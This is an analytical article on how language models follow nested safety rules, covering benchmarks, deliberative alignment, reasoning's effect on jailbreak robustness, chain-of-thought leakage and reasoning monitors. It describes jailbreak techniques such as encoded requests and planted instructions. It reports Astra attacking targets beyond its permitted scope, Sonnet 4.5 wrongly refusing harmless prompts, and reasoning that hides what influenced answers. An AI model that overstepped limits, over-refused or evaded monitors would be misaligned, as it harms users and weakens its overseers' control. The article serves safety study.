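One failed case involved a contract under which unpaid fees earn interest unless the parties have a written agreement to postpone payment. Someone had only sent an email promising to draft such an agreement, so the exception didn't apply and interest was due. The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement but concluded that its absence stopped the interest. This reversed the exception, an error that can occur without a long chain of rules. In another case, a model correctly concluded that a corrected disclosure removed the need to notify anyone, then failed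 to use that conclusion when it applied two later rules.

Irrelevant rules were part of the difficulty. MiniMax M2.7 scored 40.5 points when it received only the five relevant rules and 25.4 when it had to pick them out of 200. But 40.5 is still a poor score, even though the model didn't have to search for the rules. When models cited all five relevant rules, about three quarters of their answers still had errors in linking the steps.

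Models also scored lower on nested conditions in a test with videos. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models instructions such as "if the video shows this, do one thing, and if it shows that, do another". Gemini 3 Pro fully satisfied 59.2 percent of the instructions with one level of conditions and 46.0 percent of those whose conditions formed a tree. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 16.9 and 7.6 percent. However, a tree contains more conditions to check against the video, so the models may have followed the wrong branch because they misjudged what they saw.

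### An exception missed seventy times

The most direct test of nested exceptions comes from a company with a product to sell. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared language models with a rule engine made by Aethis, the company behind the study. One set of 68 cases uses an invented law on who may fly a spacecraft:

1. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
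2. People aged 60 or over are exempt.
3. That exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

Let $R$ mean that the applicant has the hours and licence, $S$ that they are 60 or over, $O$ that the mission is orbital, and $V$ that they have 1,000 hours. The applicant meets this part of the law if

$$R \lor (S \land \neg O) \lor V.$$

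The prompt gives each applicant's age, hours and licence directly. In theory, a small, fixed number of layers is enough, as with an ordered list of exceptions.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 cases right. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model made the same mistake on each case every time, so a majority vote would not have helped. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, apparently because it treated the exemption in rule 4 as if it depended on age.

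By April, a model with the same name got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same prompt, though Anthropic had not announced a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 over the same period. The cause of these changes is unknown, but a failure that disappears within weeks is unlikely to come from a fixed number of layers. The changes also show that a company can't test a model on its policy once and assume the result will last.

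The required answer format may have made the task harder, because models had to state whether the applicant was eligible before giving their reasons. Unless a model reasoned privately first, it had to decide within the first few tokens of its answer.

A more specific prompt, which told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions, reduced the number of correct answers from 61 to 44. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who should have failed, including a group with 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum. In a safety policy, a similar prompt might stop an assistant from refusing in emergencies but also lead it to mistake other situations for emergencies.

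Simpson and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 insurance cases with little reasoning. The model solved all 11 in a later test, and they found no saved program that could reproduce the original result. They also corrected a score for GPT-5.3 from 3 to 7 out of 11, because their software had cut off some answers.

The company deserves credit for these corrections, but the study is still weak evidence about models in general. Some of the hardest spacecraft cases were written after the researchers had seen where models failed. The engine's perfect score on all 225 cases in the main benchmark is also not very informative, because the rules it executes define the correct answers.

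### Separating the causes

The tests overlap in the factors they change, so no single score is enough to measure how much depth matters. The table gives the most useful comparison for each factor.

| Factor | Comparison | Result | Held constant | Also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule depth | Yu and colleagues, depth two to four | Average score falls from 68 to 31 | Five relevant rules in a pool of 200 | The scenarios and their length |
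| Number of rules | Eliav, 10 to 80 rules | Sonnet 5's perfect essays fall from 94% to 0% | Rule depth of one, no deliberate conflicts | Length of the rule list |
| Number of rules, without a longer text to edit | Kutomanov, word replacements | GPT-4o mini handles about 37 rules at 95% accuracy | Type of rule; the statistical model adjusts for text length | Length of the rule list |
| Text length | Eliav, finding one fact | At least 98% correct up to 64,000 tokens | Type of question, no rules to combine | Some of the facts asked about |
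| Unfamiliar terms | Zhang and colleagues, SafePyramid's second to third level, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5's exact answers fall from 52% to 12% | Types of rules | 15% more rules and a longer text |
| Conflict | Zhang and colleagues, 6 to 12 levels of authority | Accuracy falls by 7 to 24 points | Number of winning instructions | Total number of instructions |

PROLONG isolates the effect of depth better than RuleWeaver because its shallow and deep questions are about the same text, although its rules are formal and use meaningless names. Accuracy in PROLONG fell by 17 points between depths of zero and ten, so depth alone probably doesn't explain RuleWeaver's 37-point drop over just two levels. RuleWeaver's scenarios and grading likely account for some of that drop.

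A decisive test would use one policy in ordinary language and change only the number of steps needed to settle a case. For the health assistant, the prompt could state that the user has a school account (four steps), that the user is a minor (three steps), or that restricted mode is on (two steps). The rules, text length and correct answer would stay the same. If accuracy rose as the number of steps fell, reasoning depth would be the most likely cause.

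### Letting software apply the rules

A company can avoid the depth problem by having ordinary software apply the rules. In the system that Simpson and colleagues describe, a language model translates a law or policy into formal rules once, and experts write test cases to check the translation. An SMT solver, which evaluates logical and arithmetic conditions, then works out the result for each new case.

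The engine always applies the formal rules correctly to the facts it receives. It gives the same answer every time, distinguishes 499 from 500, and is as reliable on a chain of forty rules as on a chain of four. Its answer can still be wrong if the formal rules don't match what the policy's writers meant, or if the facts are wrong.

Rules with clear conditions, such as "Decline if consent is required and not on file," are the easiest to translate. OpenAI's instruction to take extra care with dangerous substances when talking to teenagers is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as extra care. Much of Claude's constitution asks the model to weigh principles against one another, which gives an engine little to execute. A wrong translation also produces the same wrong answer in every case it affects until someone notices.

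A language model usually has to extract the facts from the conversation. Simpson and colleagues tested this arrangement on 949 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. Together they answered 900 questions correctly, compared with 871 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 879 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone.

Most of the gain over Sonnet 4.6 came from three tasks that the company had chosen because their rules have several parts. On those tasks, the combined system got 96 of 99 questions right and Sonnet 4.6 got 75. On six tasks chosen at random, the lead was only 804 to 796 out of 850, which could easily be chance. These six tasks mostly depend on a single clause, so the engine adds little to the model's reading. The system made 46 of its 49 errors on them.

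SafePyramid's results point to the same weakness. GPT-5.5 made at least one mistake on over half of the policies, even when it judged independent rules one at a time. An engine that relied on those judgements could not correct the wrong ones, though it might need fewer judgements, since a decision about one reply can depend on only a few facts.

For the health assistant, the engine would apply the emergency exception only if the language model labeled the message an emergency. If the model labels "my friend took twenty tablets and won't wake up" as not an emergency, the engine will follow its rules and refuse to answer.

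Facts can also get lost when one component passes its findings to another. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this on simulated bank checks for money laundering. Language models acted as the bank's analysts, and the customer's replies were scripted. In the first design, a single model handled the whole case. In the second, three models worked in sequence, and each later model saw only the previous one's summary. In the third, a coordinating model assigned tasks to other models and read their reports.

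| Relevant facts lost between components | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three models in sequence | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
| Coordinator and assistants | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

A single model can't lose facts this way because it doesn't pass them on. It could still fail in other ways, and the models handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the study is better evidence of how information gets lost than of which design is best.

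The effect of losing a fact depended on which fact was lost. In one type of case, the summary left out a company's hidden owner, and the bank failed to investigate. In another, it left out a date of birth and nationality showing that a customer was not the politician with the same name, and the bank raised a false alarm. Li and Wang suggest specifying what every handoff must contain. For the health assistant, that could mean a form with required fields for the substance, the amount taken and whether the person is awake. If an answer were missing, the assistant would ask the user for it before the engine decided anything.

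## Does reasoning about the rules before answering improve compliance?

Reasoning usually makes a model more likely to follow its rules. The gain is small on ordinary safety tests, because recent models already get most cases right without reasoning. It is much larger when a model has to rank or combine several instructions. Reasoning made compliance worse in a few tests, including one with 70,000 disguised harmful requests.

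### How a model learns to reason over a policy

Until late 2024, companies taught safety rules mostly through examples. People or other models judged which answers complied with a policy, and the model being trained saw the judgements but not the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to this approach because it makes a model guess the rules from examples and answer instantly. OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of the rules and how to reason about them.

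1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It sorts safety-related requests by category and puts the policy for that category in the system prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model that can see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites a policy it cannot see, so it learns the policy's content.
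5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the same judge supplies the reward.

No person has to write the reasoning or label the answers.

If a company trained the health assistant this way, the assistant's five rules would be in the prompt at step 2, and the model would reason in writing from "school account" to "decline". After step 4, only the student's question and that reasoning would remain. Deliberative alignment therefore stores the rules in the model's weights. Models are worst at combining facts in a single pass when the facts are stored there, but they can usually combine them in writing, as deliberative alignment trains them to do.

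One of OpenAI's examples does need several dependent steps, because the model has to decode the request before it can apply the policy. A user asks o1 how to take untraceable payments for an adult website so that the police can't find him. He encodes the request by shifting each letter 13 places and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the wish to evade the police, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and decides to refuse.

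OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing more harmless requests. But these models differ in far more than whether they reason over a policy, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

### Later versions of the method

In 2025, OpenAI kept the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages for GPT-5 but used them to train the model to give the most helpful answer the policy allows. This matters most for requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, where refusing outright and complying fully can both be wrong.

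OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes broader training in which Astra worked through a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice. Its post-training also included the rules for users under 18. Astra outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of under-18 tests, but again, much else had changed between the two models.

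A weaker model may do better reasoning about cases than about detailed rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on reasoning about varied cases made open models safer and reduced wrongful refusals. It also generalised better than relying on a fixed list of rules. For a chain of rules, cases help by showing every step from the facts to the answer. But the model may learn a slightly different rule that happens to fit all the cases.

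### The same model with reasoning on and off

The cleanest comparison is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). The company tested four models with and without extended thinking, its name for written reasoning before the answer. The standard test used about 6,000 handwritten prompts and covered seven languages. A harder test, in English only, had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 topics. The harmful prompts had a disguised purpose, and the harmless ones contained an innocent question surrounded by elaborate justifications.

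The table gives failure rates in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

| | Harmful answers, standard | Harmful answers, harder | Wrongful refusals, standard | Wrongful refusals, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.56 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.87 → 0.58 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63 → 1.47 | 1.56 → 1.65 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
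| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55 → 1.05 | 0.95 → 1.81 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 7.15 → 4.87 |

On the standard test, thinking before answering reduced harmful answers by 32 to 58 percent, or at most about one fewer harmful answer per hundred requests.

Thinking helped Sonnet 4.5 most on the harder harmless prompts. Without thinking, it refused nearly 12 percent of them. Anthropic found that the model tends to treat a detailed backstory as a possible attempt to fake a legitimate purpose. In one case, it wouldn't tell a user who claimed to be a medical student which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Thinking cut refusals of these harmless prompts by more than half and barely changed the rate of harmful answers, so it seems to have made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

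The results were different for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Thinking reduced its wrongful refusals on the harder test but nearly doubled its harmful answers, an increase well outside the error bars. Haiku apparently became more likely to answer any request, harmful or not, which would look like an improvement to a company that measured only wrongful refusals.

These tests provide little evidence about rule chains, since most of the prompts seem to depend on a single rule. The best comparison for tasks with several interacting instructions is the benchmark with up to twelve levels of authority, where reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks by 45 points.

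Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret because differences in training could also explain the results. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that leading reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models on safety, or more so. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models factual questions and then disputed their correct answers eight times. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy but averaged 86 percent under pressure, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o. Neither the questions nor the pushback in this study involved a policy.

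Comparisons with reasoning on and off are also becoming rarer. Claude Fable 5.1 is available only with thinking enabled, and OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra without reasoning.

### Written rules still help a model that reasons

Most reasoning models gain a lot from seeing the relevant rules in the prompt. If deliberative training worked perfectly, they would gain nothing, because they would already recall every relevant rule.

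Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model, with thinking on, without a system prompt and with the claude.ai prompt, which includes safety instructions. The prompt cut the rate of harmful answers from 5.33 to 0.47 percent, while wrongful refusals rose from zero to 0.34 percent. The model handled 84 percent of longer conversations about child safety appropriately without the prompt and 100 percent with it.

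Many of the failures without a prompt did not involve long chains of rules. Typically, the model refused the explicit request but then supplied related practical detail, so it applied the rule to the request but not to the rest of its answer. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

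OpenAI ran a similar comparison on simulated office work. Its confirmation policy lists actions that a model must get the user's approval for before taking, such as making purchases or sending certain messages.

| Runs with an unintended outcome | Without the policy in the prompt | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
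| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol's unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. Astra gained little because it was already careful without the policy. OpenAI had trained Astra both to take care with consequential actions and to follow this policy, so better training can evidently replace much of the prompt's effect.

### Does safety reasoning have to grow with the request?

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning fails against jailbreaks when too little of it concerns safety. They measured this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity. Prompts at the lowest level are direct requests, those at the middle level use devices such as role-play, and those at the highest use ciphers, code or multi-step tasks.

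| Level | Average length of reasoning | Safety share when the model complied | Safety share when it refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 tokens | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 tokens | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,096 tokens | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

The safety share fell as requests became more complex and was always higher when the model refused. Wei and colleagues conclude from these findings and a theorem that safety reasoning must grow with the complexity of the request.

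The theorem treats a request as an average of one harmful goal and $k$ harmless wrappers, such as a fictional setting. If the bare goal would produce a warning signal of strength $\delta$, the wrappers dilute it to $\delta/(k+1)$. Each of $t$ safety statements in the reasoning adds to the signal, by an amount that depends on a constant $\eta$. The model refuses once the signal is back to $\delta$:

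$$\frac{\delta + \eta\, t\,(1-\delta)}{k+1} \ge \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\delta}{\eta(1-\delta)}\,k.$$

With $\delta = \eta = 0.5$, the model needs two safety statements per wrapper.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Every safety statement in the proof already identifies the harmful goal, so the $t$ statements repeat one judgement without building on each other. The proof needs more than one only because its simplified model averages over the whole request. A real transformer can concentrate its attention, so one statement might be enough. After writing "the user wants to evade the police", it could rely on that sentence and ignore the role-play.

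The measurements don't clearly show that more safety reasoning is necessary either. Multiplying the average reasoning length by the safety share gives roughly 200 tokens of safety reasoning for refusals at the first level, 300 at the second and 270 at the third. These figures are approximate because the average length covers both refusals and failures. The share fell mainly because the rest of the reasoning got longer. It is also unclear whether safety reasoning leads to refusal or the reverse. Wei and colleagues counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a string such as "harm", "illegal" or "cannot", and a model that has already decided to refuse will naturally write more of these sentences.

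Their training experiment is better evidence. It uses Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO), which first trains a model to begin its reasoning with a passage about safety. The passage is two or three sentences long for a direct request and at least eight for a complex one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for matching the passage's length and depth to the request, and separately for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

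After training, the share of successful attacks on the WildJailbreak test fell from 62.3 to 7.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 70.9 to 15.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 68.7 to 5.6 percent for a small DeepSeek model. But Qwen3-8B also failed to comply with more harmless requests that sound dangerous, 9.6 percent compared with 0.8 percent before training.

Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with parts of the method removed.

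| Training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Opening safety passage only, no reinforcement learning | 36.1% |
| Reward for suitable safety reasoning only | 34.4% |
| Reward for the right final response only | 22.3% |
| Both rewards | 15.8% |

Rewarding suitable safety reasoning had almost no effect by itself, but it helped when combined with the reward for the final response. Near the end of training, the judge still rated 76 percent of this model's safety passages as inadequate for the request, usually because they were too short, yet most attacks failed. The judge was the untrained version of the same model and may have been too strict. Still, the results are better evidence for having a model consider safety first than for the idea that its safety reasoning must keep getting longer. Wei and colleagues did not run a comparison with safety passages of one fixed length,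 which would separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that models may not need written reasoning to resist a jailbreak. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained safety reasoning into the layers of several models, so that they reach a safe conclusion in a single pass. The attack success rate was 43 percent lower than with strong alternative methods. If this result holds up, resisting many jailbreaks takes fairly few steps of reasoning.

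### When reasoning lowers compliance

Reasoning can also make models worse at following simple instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, and one with combinations of constraints. Prompting models to reason first generally lowered their accuracy on both. It sometimes helped with formatting and exact wording, but models also overlooked simple constraints while working on the content, or added explanations that the instructions prohibited.

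The study's explanation is that reasoning draws attention away from the instruction. The researchers measured the models' attention to the words that stated the constraints and found that it often fell when the models reasoned. They also tested remedies, including giving models examples and having them check their own drafts. The most effective was a separate classifier that decided whether the model should reason about each request.

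*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training models on long chains of reasoning often made them worse at obeying extra instructions in mathematical tasks, especially as their output got longer. Repeating the instruction after the reasoning recovered some of the loss but lowered mathematical accuracy.

Both studies are old for this field, and developers have since trained models on instructions and reasoning together, but the mechanism is still plausible for safety rules. A model can easily follow a rule such as "include the poison helpline number in every refusal", but it could also easily omit the number after two thousand tokens of reasoning about consent forms. Ordinary software could add the number instead.

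A model can also consider a rule throughout its reasoning and still break it, and wording the rule more clearly can help more than reasoning about a vague version. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra discussed the permitted scope in its reasoning every time but still often exceeded it. Astra frequently suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have affected its behaviour.

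### Do the gains follow rule depth?

In theory, writing out the steps should help most when each conclusion depends on the one before, and help little when a model misreads a single rule. The formal tests fit this well, since Qwen 3 could solve layered Horn rules when it wrote out its steps but not when it had to answer directly.

The failures on single rules fit this too. On SafePyramid's first level, for example, models misread conversations even at their highest reasoning setting. Astra's violations and Fable 5.1's advice on injections are similar cases, where the difficulty was in judging how far a rule extends.

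Reasoning removed 54 percent of GPT-5.4's failures on conflicting instructions and 44 percent of Sonnet 4.5's failures on harmful requests. The gains in points differ much more, at 45 for GPT-5.4 and one for Sonnet, mainly because GPT-5.4 had far more failures to begin with. Choosing the highest-ranked of several conflicting instructions is also a shallow task, so GPT-5.4 probably benefited more from having room to list and compare the instructions than from extra serial depth.

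None of these comparisons tests an ordinary-language policy at different depths, both with and without reasoning. A company could do this with the health assistant, using prompts that leave the model four, three or two steps from the answer. If written reasoning helps by adding depth, it should improve compliance more as the number of steps grows. An equal improvement at every depth would suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model read the rules more carefully.

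## Does written reasoning open new ways to break the rules?

Written reasoning opens new ways to break the rules. Each conclusion a model writes becomes input for the next step, so one false conclusion can corrupt the rest of the chain. The text can also contain secrets or dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. But it lets a monitor find the step where the model went wrong, if the text reflects how the model actually decided.

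### How one misreading spreads

Suppose a sixteen-year-old with an account from Hillside College asks the health assistant how many paracetamol tablets to take for a headache. Nobody has tried to deceive the assistant, but it mistakes Hillside, a secondary school, for a university because of the word "College" in its name.

| Step | Correct reasoning | Reasoning after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
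| 1 | A school issued the account, so the user is a minor | A university issued the account, so the user is an adult |
| 2 | Restricted mode is on | Restricted mode is off |
| 3 | The question requires consent | The question does not require consent |
| 4 | No consent is on file, so decline | Give the dose |

After the misreading, steps 2 to 4 all follow correctly from step 1. A reviewer who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong.

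The assistant could make the same mistake in a single pass, but written reasoning can state a guess as a fact. If the model considers a university 70 percent likely, its internal state can still represent that uncertainty through the remaining layers. Once it writes "the user is an adult", later steps build on a sentence that leaves the uncertainty out.

The model can still recover, because the college's name remains in the prompt and a later step can return to it. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on coped well with wrong answers earlier in a conversation. Recovering from an error in the current reasoning may be harder, though. The emergency exception is also safer than the other rules because it doesn't depend on the account.

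Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, call this kind of error misinterpretation. The other five types in their classification are invalid inferences, calculation errors, loops, drifting off the task and jumping to a conclusion. Three PhD students marked the first wrong step in reasoning about mathematics, logic and code. Invalid inferences and calculation errors were the most common when nobody had interfered with the model, but misinterpretation also occurred.

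Outsiders can also use the input to plant a false step in a model's reasoning. In one test on school mathematics, this led two models to a wrong answer in 82 and 89 percent of cases. When another model monitored the reasoning, the rate fell to at most 0.5 percent.

### Longer reasoning helps most when the rule is clear

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to manipulate. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without any extra training against attacks.

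| Task | What the attacker wanted | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | A particular wrong answer | Attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never |
| Questions about a web page | Obedience to instructions planted in the page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Unambiguous rules from the Model Spec | A violation | Attacks succeeded less often |
| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | Prohibited information | Resistance rose almost steadily |
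| Harmful requests that an attacking program could reword | Information relevant to the original request | Little evidence of improvement |

In the last test, the program often removed the harmful purpose from a request, so answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy. The grader still compared the answer with the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than a failure of the model.

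They also had forty people, who didn't know how long the model would reason, attack o1-preview. At the lowest of five reasoning-time settings, the testers needed 11.0 attempts on average to get a violation, and at the highest they needed 22.6. The three settings in between each took about 16 attempts.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, to follow safety rules under attack, a model has to distinguish instructions from other text, have rules that cover the case, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar situations. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with the last of these. By reasoning longer, the health assistant might work out that Hillside College is a secondary school, but it can't determine whether an adult education college counts as a school if the policy doesn't define "school".

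Attacks sometimes succeeded more often at first as models reasoned for longer. For example, if an attacker wants a model to give the correct answer plus one, the model has to be able to solve the problem. An attacker can also try to make a model reason less, which leaves it more vulnerable, but a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.

A follow-up study, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust. The benefit OpenAI measured fades when attackers can use the model's internal gradients or send images, but the study found that it returns if the model is already robust enough. A company therefore shouldn't expect longer reasoning to make up for weak training.

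### What happens when attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI judged only the final output in its study. Wu, Xiang and colleagues asked what would change if attackers could also read the reasoning (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, July 2025).

The study tested 12 open models with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software made a model answer when it reached the limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Robustness is the share of attacks that fail, judged first by the final answer and then by the reasoning alone.

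| Task | Robustness of the final answer as reasoning grows | Robustness of the reasoning itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B rises from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B falls from about 90% to below 20% |
| Keep a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B rises from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B falls by roughly 60% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stays around 70% | Models fall by 20–40% |

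Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token has a one in 10,000 risk of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The real risk probably varies from token to token, but a longer text always has more places where a violation can occur.

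The decline in the table partly reflects this way of counting. If a model repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning but decides to ignore it and answers correctly, the reasoning could still count as a failure.

Wu and colleagues caution that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the final answer, so a lapse that appears only in the reasoning matters less. But someone trying to steal a password succeeds once it appears in visible reasoning, and someone seeking dangerous instructions can copy them from there even if the model refuses in its final answer.

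Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, because some models use tools while they reason, and a mistaken step can have consequences before the model answers. In a simulation of this, one Phi-4 model's robustness fell from 100 to about 87 percent as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. If the health assistant could change account settings while reasoning, it might turn off restricted mode for the Hillside student and leave it off for later conversations.

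Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

A model can work out a prohibited answer in its reasoning and then refuse the request. In one case from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model described how to get a banned item past airport security and then declined to help.

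TRACE, a benchmark for guardrails, contains 5,000 examples in English and Chinese, each with a prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. Three large language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people handled cases where the models could not quote valid evidence. By these labels, 46 percent of the reasoning texts and 45 percent of the answers were unsafe.

These figures don't show how often ordinary chatbots produce unsafe reasoning, because more than half of the original prompts were unsafe and two of the four models that wrote the texts had their refusals deliberately suppressed beforehand. The benchmark also doesn't report how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer. Based on the totals, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 46 percent of cases.

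The 18 guardrails were worse at detecting unsafe text in reasoning than in prompts or answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if a guardrail catches most unsafe texts and most of the texts it flags are unsafe.

| Text | Average of 18 guardrails | YuFeng-XGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75.8 | 88.3 |
| Final answer | 70.5 | 86.1 |
| Reasoning | 66.3 | 84.3 |

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the best guardrail at judging reasoning, but it still missed 14 percent of unsafe reasoning and flagged 16 percent of safe reasoning. When the original prompts were in code, its score on reasoning dropped to 39. Most guardrails were trained on prompts and answers, which may explain part of the gap.

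A better guardrail of this kind still wouldn't catch the mistake about Hillside College. "The user is an adult" is a harmless sentence, and a normal dose of paracetamol is harmless information in most contexts. To find the error, a monitor has to compare the reasoning with the facts and the policy.

### What a monitor can see

Wang and colleagues built a monitor, a language model that checks whether another model's reasoning is correct. It reads each step as the other model writes it, together with the problem and all earlier steps. When it finds an error, it stops the other model and reports the type of error and the sentence that contains it.

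In a test on 600 faulty chains of reasoning, the monitor found the first wrong step in 92 percent, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. It was weakest on invalid inferences, at 77 percent. Without its list of error types, it found the first wrong step in only 59 percent. A compliance monitor may therefore benefit from having both the policy and a list of typical mistakes, such as applying a rule without checking the account type.

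False alarms would be a problem for a company whose assistant rarely makes mistakes. The monitor flagged 2 percent of correct chains in one collection and 6 percent in another. Suppose the health assistant misreads the account in 5 of 1,000 conversations. At these rates, the monitor would catch four or five of these errors and stop between 20 and 60 conversations with correct reasoning. The company could have the assistant try again, but it would still need to show emergency information without waiting for a second attempt.

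Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also make a structural argument for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Because a single pass has limited depth, sufficiently long reasoning has to go through the written text. People can understand that text by default because models learn to write from human language.

This argument is stronger for long plans than for published safety rules. A model that has to follow forty dependent rules probably needs to write down some intermediate conclusions. But Kimi usually followed four-hop chains, which are as long as the health assistant's, without writing anything. A model may therefore write out a short chain only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues think monitoring that relies on habit is useful but not generally robust, since training could change the habit.

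Models also have less need to write out their reasoning than before. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

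### When the text leaves out the real reason

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can omit something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* with four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details.

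They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without it. They then compared how often the model gave that answer with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. If $p_1$ is the rate with the detail and $p_0$ the lower rate without it, the detail influenced at least this share of the answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

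For example, if a model is right 50 percent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that required written reasoning and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent, but the models almost never mentioned either influence.

Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis can be reasonable. The problem is that a person reading the text would not learn that it had affected the result. The method also compares rates over many runs, so it can't identify which individual answers the patient's sex affected.

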